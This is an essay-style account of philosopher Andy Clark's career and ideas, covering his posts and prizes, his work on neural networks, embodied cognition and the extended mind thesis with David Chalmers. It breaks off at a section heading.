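# Andy Clark: career and work in the philosophy of mind

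## Education, university posts and honours

Andy Clark, born in London in 1957, is a British philosopher of mind and Professor of Cognitive Philosophy at the University of Sussex. He has written books on artificial neural networks, on the extended mind thesis (the claim that objects outside the body, such as a notebook, can be part of a person's mind) and on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. In all of them he asks what a mind is made of and where it stops, though his emphasis has changed several times. In an interview with Richard Marshall for the magazine 3:AM, he recalled the philosopher Jesse Prinz asking, in effect, what held his various views together. Prinz suggested that readers could use each framework to try out a way of seeing themselves, and that none had to be the whole truth. Clark, who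 had wondered whether he was being "fickle", found this comforting.

Much of Clark's early writing disputes the classical view of the mind, on which thinking is the manipulation of language-like symbols by rules, as in a conventional computer program. Such a program might store "Socrates is a man" and "every man is mortal" as strings of symbols and derive a third string by applying a rule to them. The strings serve as mental representations, which are inner states that stand for something and guide behaviour. A philosopher can reject the sentence-like symbols and keep the representations, since a map also stands for something. Functionalism is the separate doctrine that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. On this view, a creature with silicon in place of neurons could be in pain if its inner state played the role that pain plays in us. Wadham (2014), in *Representation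 Rectified*, points out that Clark acknowledges that the argument for the extended mind relies on a version of functionalism developed by Frank Jackson and David Braddon-Mitchell.

### Stirling and the doctoral thesis

Clark was the first in his family to go to university. He told Marshall that he studied French literature and took philosophy as an "easy" minor. The university threw him out of the French degree "for arrogance", but by then he had found that he was good at logic and interested in AI, so he stayed with philosophy. On the Curious Advantage podcast, he said philosophy had attracted him in those years because it dealt with very big questions and could draw on any source for answers.

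In the University of Sussex's *Professor Andy Clark wins inaugural Dennett Prize* (2025), Clark says he first read Daniel Dennett in 1976, as a first-year undergraduate at the University of Stirling in Scotland. Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher who used evolutionary biology, psychology and computing to study the mind, and Clark has described his own career as an attempt to follow that lead. Clark received his BA from Stirling in 1981 and his doctorate in 1984, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Clark, Andy 1957–*.

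Clark's doctoral thesis, *Natural anti-realism* (1984), was on a more traditional subject, a dispute about meaning that the British philosopher Michael Dummett had made central. A realist about meaning holds that to understand a sentence is to know what would make it true, even if nobody could ever find out whether it is. Dummett's anti-realist replies that speakers could neither show such knowledge in how they use the sentence nor learn it from how others use it, so there is no reason to credit them with it. On this view, meaning depends instead on the circumstances in which a speaker could recognise that the sentence was warranted. The difference matters for sentences whose truth may be impossible to discover, such as those about the remote past or the mental life of animals.

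Critics complained that anti-realism leads to idealism, the view that reality depends on minds. If we cannot conceive of a truth that we would be unable to recognise, there seems to be no room for an independent world. Clark answered by adding an evolutionary theory of knowledge. Human minds evolved by natural selection in a world that existed before them, and selection has probably left them with limits and biases specific to their history. We can obtain evidence for this, and that evidence gives us grounds for believing that reality may exceed what we can grasp. So one can accept Dummett's view of meaning and still believe in a world independent of human thought.

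In the acknowledgements Clark thanked the philosophers Neil Tennant and Andrew Brennan and listed four articles drawn from the thesis. One of them, *Anti-realism and recognitional capacities*, came out in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 1985. Clark did not build his career on Dummett's problem, but in the thesis he already treats language as a tool of evolved minds, an idea consistent with his later work.

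### Posts in Britain and the United States

After his doctorate, Clark spent a year as a temporary lecturer in philosophy at the University of Glasgow. In 1985 he moved to Sussex, where over eight years he rose from lecturer to reader (the British rank just below professor) in philosophy and cognitive sciences. During this period he published his first two books, *Microcognition* (1989) and *Associative Engines* (1993). Both deal with connectionism, the study of the mind through artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. He was also a visiting fellow at the Australian National University in 1989 and lectured at Reading, in Iceland and in São Paulo.

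Washington University in St. Louis hired Clark in 1993 as professor of philosophy and director of its new Philosophy/Neuroscience/Psychology Program. According to the university, it began that year as a graduate programme with $1,320,000 from the James S. McDonnell Foundation, which gave another $880,000 in 1995. Its premise was that no single discipline could explain the mind. Neuroscientists would study the brain, psychologists and linguists would study what people do with it, and philosophers would work on the concepts. The programme later admitted undergraduates, the first of whom graduated in 1999.

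In St. Louis, Clark extended his work from the brain to the body and its surroundings. He published *Being There*, on their role in thinking, in 1997, and "The Extended Mind", written with the philosopher David Chalmers, in 1998. "Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind" (Clark, 1998) opens with a section headed "the rediscovery of the body and of the world".

From 2000 to 2002 Clark was back at Sussex, now as a full professor, and in 2001 he published *Mindware*, an introduction to the philosophy of cognitive science. From 2002 to 2004 he was professor of philosophy at Indiana University in Bloomington and, as the online science magazine Edge also records, director of the university's Cognitive Science Program. Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychologists, computer scientists, linguists, neuroscientists and philosophers, so the job resembled the one in St. Louis. While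 there, he published *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), in which he argues that people who rely on spectacles and pacemakers are already part machine.

In August 2004 Clark took the Chair of Logic and Metaphysics at the University of Edinburgh. It was his longest appointment, during which he headed the philosophy department from 2008 to 2011. He finished two of his main books there. *Supersizing the Mind* (2008) defends the extended mind against its critics, and *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016) sets out predictive processing at length.

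Published accounts disagree about when he left. In November 2018 Leiter Reports' *Clark from Edinburgh to Sussex*, a notice on a blog that follows appointments in academic philosophy, announced that he would become Professor of Philosophy and Informatics at Sussex from January 2019, with an affiliation to its Sackler Centre for Consciousness Science. The blog expected the move to lift the Sussex doctoral programme into the British top 15 and to push Edinburgh out of the top five. A biography from the Swedish publisher, Bokförlaget Stolpe's *Andy Clark*, has him at Edinburgh until 2021 and gives no reason for the later year. The employer's record ought to settle the matter. The University of Edinburgh, in *Distributed cognition*, a case study for the 2021 national assessment of research, gives his employment as August 2004 to December 2018, and the 

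 British Academy's *Professor Andy Clark FBA* has the same closing year. Clark therefore moved to Sussex, for the third time, in January 2019.

| Years | Post | Main books |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–85 | Temporary lecturer, Glasgow | |
| 1985–93 | Lecturer, then reader, Sussex | *Microcognition* (1989), *Associative Engines* (1993) |
| 1993–2000 | Professor and programme director, Washington University in St. Louis | *Being There* (1997) |
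| 2000–02 | Professor, Sussex | *Mindware* (2001) |
| 2002–04 | Professor and programme director, Indiana | *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) |
| 2004–18 | Professor of Logic and Metaphysics, Edinburgh | *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016) |
| 2019– | Professor, Sussex | *The Experience Machine* (2023) |

### Fellowships, lectures and the Dennett Prize

Clark is a fellow of two national academies. The Royal Society of Edinburgh, Scotland's academy for the sciences and humanities, elected him in 2007, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Royal Society of Edinburgh (External organisation)*. The British Academy (2015), the United Kingdom's academy for the humanities and social sciences, listed him among its new fellows that year. He was also a distinguished visiting fellow at the Sage Center for the Study of the Mind in Santa Barbara, California, in 2011.

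In 2016 he gave the Chandaria Lectures, an annual series at the University of London's School of Advanced Study. The Institute of Philosophy's *The Chandaria Lectures 2016* (2016) lists the third lecture as "The Future of Prediction" and includes among its topics whether predictive processing could explain all of cognition and whether any evidence could refute it. Stammers (2017), in *Chandaria Lectures*, reported that Clark applied the theory to long-term plans as well as to perception, using the example of someone who wants to sail a yacht around the world and so comes to expect to pass the necessary exam. Three of his former doctoral students were then editing a volume of essays about his work, *Clark and his Critics*, which Clark told Marshall was "a scarily end-of-working-life kind of title".

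Clark's most recent major honour is the Dennett Prize, which rewards significant advances in the philosophy of mind, cognitive science, evolutionary biology and artificial intelligence. The prize committee unanimously chose him from 14 applications as the first winner, according to the International Center for Consciousness Studies' *Winner of the Dennett Prize 2024*, published on 18 December 2024. Sussex published its own notice the following January.

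Clark received the prize in July 2025 at the Center's conference, in a historic cinema in Heraklion, Crete, and gave the Daniel Dennett Lecture at the ceremony. The award was $10,000 and a replica of a soapstone crusader that Dennett had carved, according to the Center's *Andy Clark Receives First-Ever Dennett Prize at ICCS 2025 in Heraklion* (2025). Clark spoke there of having "a kind of internal Dan", a critic who has to approve his ideas before he shares them. He then joined the committee for the next prize (*Dennett Prize 2026*, 2025). It went to the theoretical psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (*The Winner of the Dennett Prize 2026*, 2026), who had sat on the committee that chose Clark.

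### Work outside Sussex and the present post

Clark's connection with Google dates from at least October 2017, when he spoke at the company's London headquarters. He spoke there again in January 2019 and had a talk at Google Berlin planned for January 2022. *Expecting Ourselves*, a report in the European Commission's research database CORDIS, lists all three talks as activities of XSPECT, his European Research Council project on prediction and conscious experience. Marta Garnelo, a researcher from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, also attended the project's first workshop.

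The closest collaboration began in 2018. A principal designer at Google had read about Clark's ideas in the press and invited him to consult for six months on the future of AI assistants. Clark worked with a team of about 50 people, who had never worked with a philosopher before, and wrote three internal essays with them. The designer testified that the team had been thinking of a system in which everything passes through a single entity, and that Clark's research led them to consider several entities working together "as a form of Extended Mind". It is hard to tell how much this changed at Google, because a non-disclosure agreement covers the products and the University of Edinburgh gathered the testimony for an assessment in which universities must show that their research has had influence. The relationship continued in some form, since Penguin's *Andy Clark* describes him as an occasional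 academic consultant for Google UK.

He also joined the advisory board of CyborgNest, a small London company that tries to create new human senses. Its first product, the North Sense, attaches to the chest and vibrates when the wearer faces north. The chief executive said Clark's books led the company to leave out a screen and buttons, so that the device would work more like a sense organ than a gadget.

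Penguin lists a second professorship for Clark, at Macquarie University in Sydney, but does not say when it began. His ties there go back some years. In *Predictive Engines*, Menary (2017) announced a three-day Macquarie conference on Clark and predictive processing for that December. *Andy Clark talks at Macquarie December 4th and 5th* (Menary, 2024) advertised a visit during which Clark was to discuss, among other topics, how an organism's needs and goals influence what it perceives.

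Clark is still based mainly at Sussex. The University of Sussex's *Prof Andy Clark* gives his title as Professor of Cognitive Philosophy in the School of Media, Arts and Humanities, and the university's prize notice also places him in the School of Engineering and Informatics. The British Academy still lists him as Professor of Philosophy and Informatics, his title when he arrived at Sussex. He is one of four leaders of XSCAPE, a European Research Council project on how human-made objects shape attention and thought, which began in November 2021 and runs until 31 October 2027.

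## Neural networks, robots and the embodied mind

Clark took up connectionism at Sussex in the late 1980s, when it was new and fashionable. David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group had published the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* in 1986, and philosophers were arguing over whether the networks it described amounted to a new theory of the mind. Clark thought they might, largely because of how a network stores what it has learned.

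### How a network stores patterns

The strength of each connection in a network is a number called its weight. The weight multiplies the signal passing along the connection, and each unit adds up the signals it receives. The activity of the units changes with every input, but the weights persist and are the network's only long-term memory.

Suppose that a network has four units, each of which can be on (1) or off (−1), and that it has to store two patterns, A = (1, 1, −1, −1) and B = (1, −1, 1, −1). One simple rule sets the weight between two units. Multiply their values in A, multiply their values in B, add the two products and divide by 4. Units 1 and 4 have opposite values in both patterns, so their weight is (−1 − 1)/4 = −0.5. Units 1 and 2 agree in A and disagree in B, so their weight is (1 − 1)/4 = 0. In matrix terms, the rule takes the outer product of each pattern with itself, adds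 the two and divides by 4. It gives these weights:

| | From unit 1 | From unit 2 | From unit 3 | From unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To unit 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| To unit 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| To unit 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| To unit 4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The memory can be tested by setting the units to A and letting each one add up its weighted signals. Unit 1 receives 0.5 × 1 from itself and −0.5 × −1 from unit 4, which makes 1. The same sum for units 2, 3 and 4 gives 1, −1 and −1, so the network returns A. If the units start at B, the same weights give 1, −1, 1 and −1, which is B. The two patterns do not interfere with each other because they are orthogonal, which means that the products of their corresponding values add up to zero. Patterns that overlapped more would interfere.

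The network can also repair a damaged pattern. If it receives A with the last value missing, (1, 1, −1, 0), the sums are 0.5, 1, −1 and −0.5. Their signs all match those of A, so units that turn on for positive sums and off for negative ones restore A.

The network stores A and B in the same set of weights, which connectionists call superposition. If it had stored A alone, every weight would be 0.25 or −0.25. Adding B doubled half of these weights and cancelled the rest, so no entry in the table belongs to only one pattern.

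### *Microcognition* and the 007 principle

In a program built on the classical view, a programmer can find the string that means "Socrates is a man" and delete it without changing the others. Clark called such systems "semantically transparent" because their working parts match the words we use to describe what they think. Colombo, Irvine and Stapleton (2019), in *Andy Clark and His Critics*, present his case against transparency as one of the two main lines of his work. Clark argues that a system can have real thoughts about the world even if none of its inner parts matches a word or a sentence. We may truthfully say that someone believes the pub is open even if a neuroscientist finds nothing in the brain that corresponds to "pub" or "open".

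In the fourth chapter of *Microcognition*, Clark uses evolution to explain why we should expect a brain to be like this. His "007 principle" holds that a creature will store and process only as much information as it needs to get the job done, or, as he later put it to Marshall, "know only what you need to know". A frog can catch flies by responding to small, dark, moving things, without a concept of a fly. Clark adds a second principle, that complex systems generally evolve by combining simpler parts that were already stable and useful by themselves. Together the two principles make it unlikely that natural selection began with an all-purpose language of symbols, though one could have been added late. Clark also accepted some classical explanations, for instance where people consciously follow rules.

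### "John loves Mary"

In 1988, a year before *Microcognition*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which raised an objection that every defender of neural networks then had to answer. Their argument starts from language. A tourist can learn one line of a phrase book without knowing the next, but any native English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Similarly, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity, and they explain it by supposing that the two thoughts, like the two sentences, consist of the same parts in a different order.

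The four-unit network shows why this is awkward for connectionists. If A stands for "John loves Mary" and B for "Mary loves John", the network can store A alone, so a mind built that way could have the first thought but be incapable of the second. A connectionist might try to fix this by giving the network separate units for John as lover and John as beloved. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that these units would be no more related to each other than either is to a unit for "has a handle". A connectionist could also build a network whose patterns have parts that recombine by rule, but Fodor and Pylyshyn say that such a network is just the hardware running a classical mind.

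Clark denied that systematicity was a discovery about minds. *Systematicity, Structured Representations and Cognitive Architecture* (Clark 1991) argues that we ascribe thoughts to a creature as a group, based on its behaviour as a whole. If an animal responded suitably to John's loving Mary but not to any other arrangement of lovers, we would not say it had the thought that John loves Mary. The way we ascribe thoughts therefore rules out a thinker who can think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John, just as the meaning of "bachelor" rules out a married one. On this view, science has to explain the flexible behaviour that leads us to ascribe thoughts to a creature.

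According to Martínez-Manrique, in *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin answered in 1993 that this makes matters worse for connectionists, because if nothing counts as a thinker unless it is systematic, every theory of thinking must account for systematicity. McLaughlin seems to be right about that. Clark's reply is useful because it blocks the quick step from the structure of our descriptions to the structure of the brain, but it supplies no mechanism for the behaviour. Today's large language models are neural networks and handle both sentences easily, so a network can clearly do what Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted. But they also wanted a reason why a network that can handle one sentence must be able to handle the other. Martínez-Manrique finds no answer on which connectionists agree.

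### Concepts that change with learning

In *Associative Engines* (1993) Clark turned from what a trained network contains to how training produces it. Fodor had described concept learning as a kind of guesswork, in which the learner combines basic concepts from a fixed stock, such as GREEN and SQUARE, using "and", "or" and "not", and tests the results against experience. Such a learner can arrive at "green and square", but it can never acquire a concept that its original stock cannot express. Clark thought that training could alter a network's stock of basic concepts, because the network groups its inputs in new ways as its weights change, and so is not limited to a fixed list. The critic Piero Scaruffi, quoted in *Clark, Andy 1957–*, took the book's main idea to be that concepts are "continuously in flux".

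In *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation*, a commentary on a talk by Clark, the philosopher David Chalmers explains how neural networks differ from classical systems. He observes that a classical system has no structure below the level of the word, so the symbol for "cat" is no more like the symbol for "dog" than it is like the symbol for "elephant". In a network that has learned to classify animals, each animal corresponds to a pattern of activity, and similar animals have similar patterns. When the network first encounters a hamster, the hamster's pattern falls near the mouse's, so the network treats the two animals similarly without needing a new rule.

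A follower of Fodor could still object that the number of units and connections is fixed before training starts, so every concept the network will ever have was already among its possible settings. This is true but proves little, because the network still has to reach those settings through training, just as someone still has to write a novel even though it was always a possible arrangement of letters.

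### Regularities that a learner cannot see

Networks of this period had a weakness that Clark examined with Chris Thornton, a computer scientist at Sussex. Clark and Thornton (1997), in *Trading spaces*, deal with regularities that barely show up in the data until the learner recodes it. A staircase light with a switch at each end is a small example:

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switches compared | Light |
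|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Same | Off |
| Up | Down | Different | On |
| Down | Up | Different | On |
| Down | Down | Same | Off |

Neither switch alone helps predict the light, which is on in half the cases whether that switch is up or down. Similarity between rows is misleading. If a learner has seen the last three rows and has to guess the first, the two most similar rows, which each differ from it by one switch, both have the light on. A learner that relies on similarity will therefore guess "on" and be wrong. But if the learner replaces the two positions with one new feature, "same" or "different", the rule is obvious.

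The new feature is hard to find because there are endless ways to recode a set of data, and no learner can try them all. Clark and Thornton argued that such problems are common in nature and that animals and people solve them all the time. They proposed that a learner avoids the search by reusing what it has already learned. It masters an easy task first, then uses the categories it formed there to recode the data for a harder one. In the first version of the paper, a Sussex report of June 1993, they objected to treating this step-by-step learning as a mere trick for saving time. They also proposed that language and culture help on a larger scale, by passing on recodings that earlier generations took a long time to find.

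Chalmers had doubts about the learning part. The usual training method, backpropagation, compares the network's output with the right answer and passes the error back through the layers to correct the weights. Chalmers guessed that teaching in a good order might improve its results by 20 or 30 per cent, but thought the problem needed something more like 200. He had heard of as many failures as successes. He suggested that evolution could have built in some of the recodings. Clark and Thornton accepted this for some cases but did not pursue it.

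Later networks have overcome much of this limit. With many layers and enormous amounts of data, they learn useful recodings for themselves. But standard training can still fail to learn a staircase rule that depends on many switches hidden among others that do nothing.

### *Being There*

If language and culture can help a learner, part of the explanation of intelligence lies outside the brain. Clark's *Being There* (1997) is about that part, and it made him one of the main advocates of embodied cognition, the view that the body and its actions do part of the work of thinking.

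One of Clark's examples is a factory robot arm that has to fit one tight component into another. An engineer can write a program that constantly measures the arm's position and corrects it. Or the engineer can mount the arm on rubber joints, which let the parts jiggle into place without the great deal of computing otherwise needed.

Herbert, a robot from Rodney Brooks's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used similarly simple methods to carry out a whole task, collecting empty drink cans. It had no map of the building and no overall plan. It wandered about until its sensors detected something shaped like a table, then went up to it and turned until a can was straight ahead. Once the wheels stopped, the arm reached out, and the hand closed when it touched a can. Each routine left the robot in the situation that triggered the next.

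Herbert showed that sensible-looking behaviour needs much less internal machinery than one would think. It is more doubtful whether it showed anything about minds. In a review of *Being There*, Hooker (1998) complains that Clark calls such robots "autonomous agents" without asking what autonomy is. A living thing has to keep itself going, and Herbert did not do this. A robot "turtle" that Grey Walter built in the 1950s was cruder, but it could find a socket and recharge itself. Clark admitted that he had not analysed the term.

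The studies of infants are better evidence, because infants certainly have minds. Newborn babies make stepping movements when an adult holds them upright, but they stop at about two months. The developmental psychologist Esther Thelen and her colleagues found that the steps returned when the baby's legs were in water. The steps had stopped because the legs had become too heavy for the muscles, not because the maturing brain had switched them off. Thelen's group also found that older babies who did not otherwise step would do so on a slow treadmill, where the belt pulled each leg back until it swung forward like a spring. So the pattern of stepping comes from the brain, the legs and the ground together, and the brain need not contain a complete set of instructions for it.

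Other infants learned to avoid steep slopes while crawling. When they began to walk, they walked straight down the same slopes and had to learn to avoid them again. In an example of the 007 principle, they had learned only how to crawl safely, and no general fact about slopes that they could apply to walking.

### Scaffolding

Clark used the word "scaffolding" for structures outside the brain that make problems easier for it to solve. His extreme example is termites, which build a mound although none of them has a plan of it. Each termite drops balls of mud where others have already dropped them, and the growing pile prompts the next kind of work, until there are walls and arches. People do something similar with maps, shelves and institutions. "Our brains make the world smart so we can be dumb in peace", Clark wrote. He cited economic research in which traders who followed very simple, "mindless"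 rules still produced more than 70 per cent of a market's efficiency, because most of that efficiency came from the rules of the market itself.

Clark considers language the most important scaffold. A sentence on paper stays the same while its author examines it, whereas patterns in a network shift with context. This gave him a better answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn than the one he had offered in 1989. Many of the stable symbols they wanted to put inside the head are in books and conversation, where a brain that is good at completing patterns can learn to use them. This answer is only partial, since the brain must already be systematic enough to learn a language.

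The idea of scaffolding has no clear limit, and Clark himself worried that it might expand until every aspect of thinking counted as a scaffold for some other aspect. Late in the book he asks whether a constantly used notebook might be part of its owner's mind. He and Chalmers later argued that it could be.

### Why Clark kept mental representation

Some of Clark's allies thought that all this made mental representation unnecessary. They drew on dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how connected things change together over time. The philosopher Tim van Gelder's favourite example was the governor of a steam engine, in which two weights spin faster as the engine speeds up, fly outwards and close the valve. The governor controls the engine's speed without any part of it measuring or calculating anything, and van Gelder suggested that a brain might control a body in the same way.

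Clark agreed that this might be true of much skilled action. When brain, body and surroundings continuously influence one another, it can be impossible to say which inner part carries which piece of information. But he called two kinds of task "representation-hungry". One is thinking about what is absent, such as next year's holiday or a war that never happened. The other is responding to things that have nothing perceptible in common, such as all the goods that belong to the pope. A governor works because the engine continuously acts on it, but next year's holiday can't act on the person thinking about it, so something in the head has to stand in for it.

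John Sutton, who reviewed the book alongside Hooker, questioned this using the example of memory. Someone who recalls the hot afternoons of childhood may have no stored item for them. The memory could come together on the spot from many scattered traces and whatever prompted it. Clark answered that he had no objection, so long as an identifiable stand-in exists during the act of remembering. The reply is fair and fits the four-unit network, where pattern A exists as a distinct item only while the units are active, and only the weights remain at other times. But Sutton's objection exposed a weakness, because Clark conceded that a tangle of inner activity with no identifiable stand-ins might conceivably guide behaviour towards absent things. Since he could not rule this out, his case for representation rests on a judgement about which mechanism is more practical.

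Clark worked with the philosopher Rick Grush on how people reach for things. Signals from a moving arm return to the brain too slowly to correct the movement in time. One solution is a circuit that imitates the arm and predicts the signals before they arrive. The same circuit could run while the arm lies still, and the person would then be imagining the movement. A researcher could, in principle, identify which activity in the circuit stands for which movement of the arm, as Clark and Grush required of a full-blooded representation. This work was an early sign of Clark's interest in the brain as a predictor.

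## The extended mind and the work with David Chalmers

David Chalmers read *Microcognition* as a graduate student and a few years later took his first job, as a postdoctoral fellow with Clark in St. Louis. The paper they wrote there, "The Extended Mind", takes up the question about the notebook that Clark had raised at the end of *Being There*.

### How the paper came about

In March 1995 Clark handed Chalmers a short article called "Mind and World: Breaching the Plastic Frontier". In a foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), Chalmers writes that the inspiration was all Clark's, and that this first draft already contained two central parts of the argument, the Tetris example and the parity principle. Chalmers had ideas about how to develop and defend the thesis, so he revised the draft under a new title. Clark covered the revision with handwritten comments, and many more versions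 followed. In "Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness", his chapter for *Andy Clark and His Critics*, Chalmers calls these papers "a wonderful record of distributed and extended cognition".

In "A Piece of iMe", Baggini's 2008 interview for *The Philosophers' Magazine*, Chalmers recalled that three journals had rejected "The Extended Mind", probably *Mind*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and *The Philosophical Review*. *Analysis* published it in 1998, and *The Philosopher's Annual* reprinted it soon afterwards.

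In a footnote, Clark and Chalmers say they are listed "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", with Clark first. Some readers took this to mean that Chalmers was arguing for a view he rejected. He denied this in the foreword and said that he had, if anything, become more confident after seeing the thesis survive ten years of objections. By then the thesis had a large literature, and Menary's *The Extended Mind* (2010) collected papers by critics and defenders, along with two replies by Clark. The science writer Carl Zimmer called the claim "bizarre" in *Extending the Mind* (2009) but thought the paper had been well ahead of its time.

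### From Tetris to Otto's notebook

In the computer game Tetris, players rotate falling blocks of different shapes to fit the gaps below. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) draw on measurements of the game by the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio. Rotating a block 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination but about 300 on the screen, including 200 to select the button. Kirsh and Maglio found that players often press the button to find out whether a block will fit, not just to position it. They called this an "epistemic action", one that changes the world to make a problem easier to solve.

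Clark and Chalmers also imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates blocks as fast as the computer does. We would presumably count what the implant does as part of the player's thinking. The button and the screen serve the same function, and the obvious difference is that they are outside the skull. An opponent can't simply cite this difference, because the dispute is about whether it matters. This reasoning leads to the parity principle, under which an outside process counts as cognitive if we would call it cognitive were it inside the head.

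In the second half of "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers turn from rotating blocks to beliefs, which a sceptic could still locate entirely in the brain. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed the museum was there even before she thought about it. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed the museum was there before he looked it up, and that his belief was partly in the notebook.

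Clark and Chalmers reject the natural objection that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and learned the address when he looked. They argue that this explanation takes "one step too many". Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed her memory held the address and then consulted her memory. Otto relies on his notebook as constantly as Inga relies on her memory, so mentioning the notebook whenever he acts adds nothing to the explanation.

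They also describe Twin Otto, who is physically the same as Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote the wrong address for the museum in his notebook, so he walks to 51st Street. If the notebook holds part of each man's belief, two people with identical brains can have different beliefs about where the museum is. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already argued that surroundings affect what people mean. On his imaginary Twin Earth, people use the word "water" for a different substance, so they mean something different by it even if their brains match ours. But Putnam's twins behave the same way, whereas Otto and Twin Otto end up on different streets. Clark and Chalmers called their view "active externalism" because the outside object affects what a person does now.

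### What functionalism contributes

The argument about Otto depends on the idea that a state is a belief because of what it does. Someone who thinks that a belief must, by definition, be a state of living neurons has no reason to accept the argument. Chalmers plays down this dependence. He rejects functionalism about consciousness and says the argument needs only a weak form of functionalism, on which a state that plays the same role as a mental state is presumably mental too. An opponent can defeat this presumption by finding a relevant difference other than location.

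This still leaves open how much detail belongs in the role. If the role is to store an address and send someone to the right street, Otto's notebook and Inga's memory both play it. If it includes the way memories fade, blend and call up other memories, only Inga's memory does. In *Supersizing the Mind* Clark favours "commonsense functionalism", which takes the role from our everyday explanations of what people do. Those explanations leave out most of the detail, so Otto's notebook can still play the role. Much of the later argument about the thesis is about whether Clark is entitled to omit that detail.

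### Notebooks, phones and web searches

Clark and Chalmers did not want every useful object to count as part of the mind, so they listed four features of Otto's notebook. He rarely acts without consulting it when its information is relevant. He can get at the information easily, and he trusts it automatically when he finds it. The information is there because he consciously accepted it in the past.

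| Condition | Otto's notebook | Contacts on a phone | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantly used | Yes | Yes, for most owners | Depends on the user |
| Easily consulted | Yes | Yes | Usually, though the user may have to sift the results |
| Automatically trusted | Yes | Yes | Only for some sites and questions |
| Accepted earlier | Yes, he wrote it down | Yes, if the owner saved the number | No, unless the user is looking up a page again |

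On the extended mind thesis, something can be part of a person's mind even if access to it is briefly interrupted. Otto can't use his notebook in the shower, just as Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep, and a phone with a flat battery is a similar case. Chalmers, who bought an iPhone in 2007, wrote that it was already part of his mind and even held some of his desires, in a list of his favourite dishes at a local restaurant. His colleague Ned Block likes to say that the thesis was false in 1995 and that smartphones have since made it true.

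Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of the conditions for most people. Critics replied that the conditions were too loose to exclude it, and that anyone who trusts Google would count as believing everything on it, a problem they called "cognitive bloat". The fourth condition, that the person has already consciously accepted the information, blocks most of this, since nobody has accepted the whole web. But Clark and Chalmers were unsure about that condition, because a person might acquire a real belief without consciously accepting it, for instance through subliminal perception. Chalmers is willing to accept whatever bloat remains as a surprising truth. Clark gave Marshall a different answer, that people also need to know what kind of thing they know. I think this answer is better for ordinary cases. A phone's owner knows before she looks that it has her sister's number,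 but she has no such knowledge of most of the web.

*Taking iPhone Seriously*, a chapter on phones with satellite navigation, argues that Clark and Chalmers's third condition, automatic trust, conflicts with our everyday responsibility to check what we rely on. A driver who follows the phone's directions without question meets the condition better than one who watches the road signs, but is a worse driver.

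### *Natural-Born Cyborgs*

Otto is an unusual case because he is ill. In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) Clark argued that healthy people are much the same, since human brains are unusually good at building tools into their routines. Someone with a watch who is asked "Do you know the time?" will often say yes before looking at it. On this view, a tool need not be under the skin, and its importance depends on how closely it fits into a person's thinking. Clark's cat Lolo had an identity chip in his neck, but Clark did not count him as a natural-born cyborg because the chip made no difference to the cat's mental life.

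Clark later found a real person who resembles Otto. Patrick Jones, a Catholic deacon in Colorado Springs, has severe memory problems after repeated brain injuries. He runs long pastoral projects with a smartphone and a web of linked notes that record whom he has met and what they decided. Clark told Marshall that destroying those notes would feel to him like a crime against the person, not just against property. The case is good evidence that people can live this way, but it can't settle whether the notes are part of Jones's mind, because someone who thinks they are only a vital tool would expect him to behave the same way.

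### Coupling, tools and *Supersizing the Mind*

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accused Clark of a mistake they called the coupling-constitution fallacy. A pencil may be closely connected, or "coupled", to the mathematician using it, but it does not follow that the pencil is part of the mathematician's thinking. Clark replied that no single neuron thinks either, and that the question is whether the pencil belongs to a larger system that does. Chalmers adds that the argument relied on the parity principle, not on a direct step from coupling to being part of the mind. He is right, but the argument then depends on whether the notebook works enough like memory.

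Adams and Aizawa also said that ink on paper has meaning only because people give it one, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own. Chalmers answers that a stored memory may also lack meaning of its own and get it from its connection with conscious thought. In his chapter for the critics' volume, Adams makes the related objection that Clark never says what cognition is and so cannot show that it extends.

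The philosopher Robert Rupert attacked the comparison between a notebook and memory. When people learn word pairs and then have to learn new partners for the same words, they often do worse because the old pairs interfere. A notebook need not show this effect. Rupert thought it simpler to say that thinking takes place in the organism and makes heavy use of tools. This accounts for the same facts, including Otto's dependence on his notebook, without extending the mind beyond the organism.

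Chalmers considers it chauvinistic to require that all memory work like human memory. A Martian whose memories never interfered with one another would still remember things. This shows that the details Rupert cites are not essential to memory, but not that a notebook has all the features that are essential. Part of Clark's answer in *Supersizing the Mind* was to concede the importance of the organism. He held that the brain remains the most active part of an extended system, and that thinking can be centred in the organism without being confined to it.

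The book also added many examples in which something outside the brain contributes more actively than a page of notes does. In one experiment by the psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues, people who had to remember a list while explaining a mathematics problem remembered more of the list when they could move their hands. Clark took this as a sign that gesturing is part of the thinking and does not merely express it. Rupert could accept the result and say that gestures help the brain, so the experiment supports embodied cognition more clearly than the extended mind.

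### Must Otto look at the notebook?

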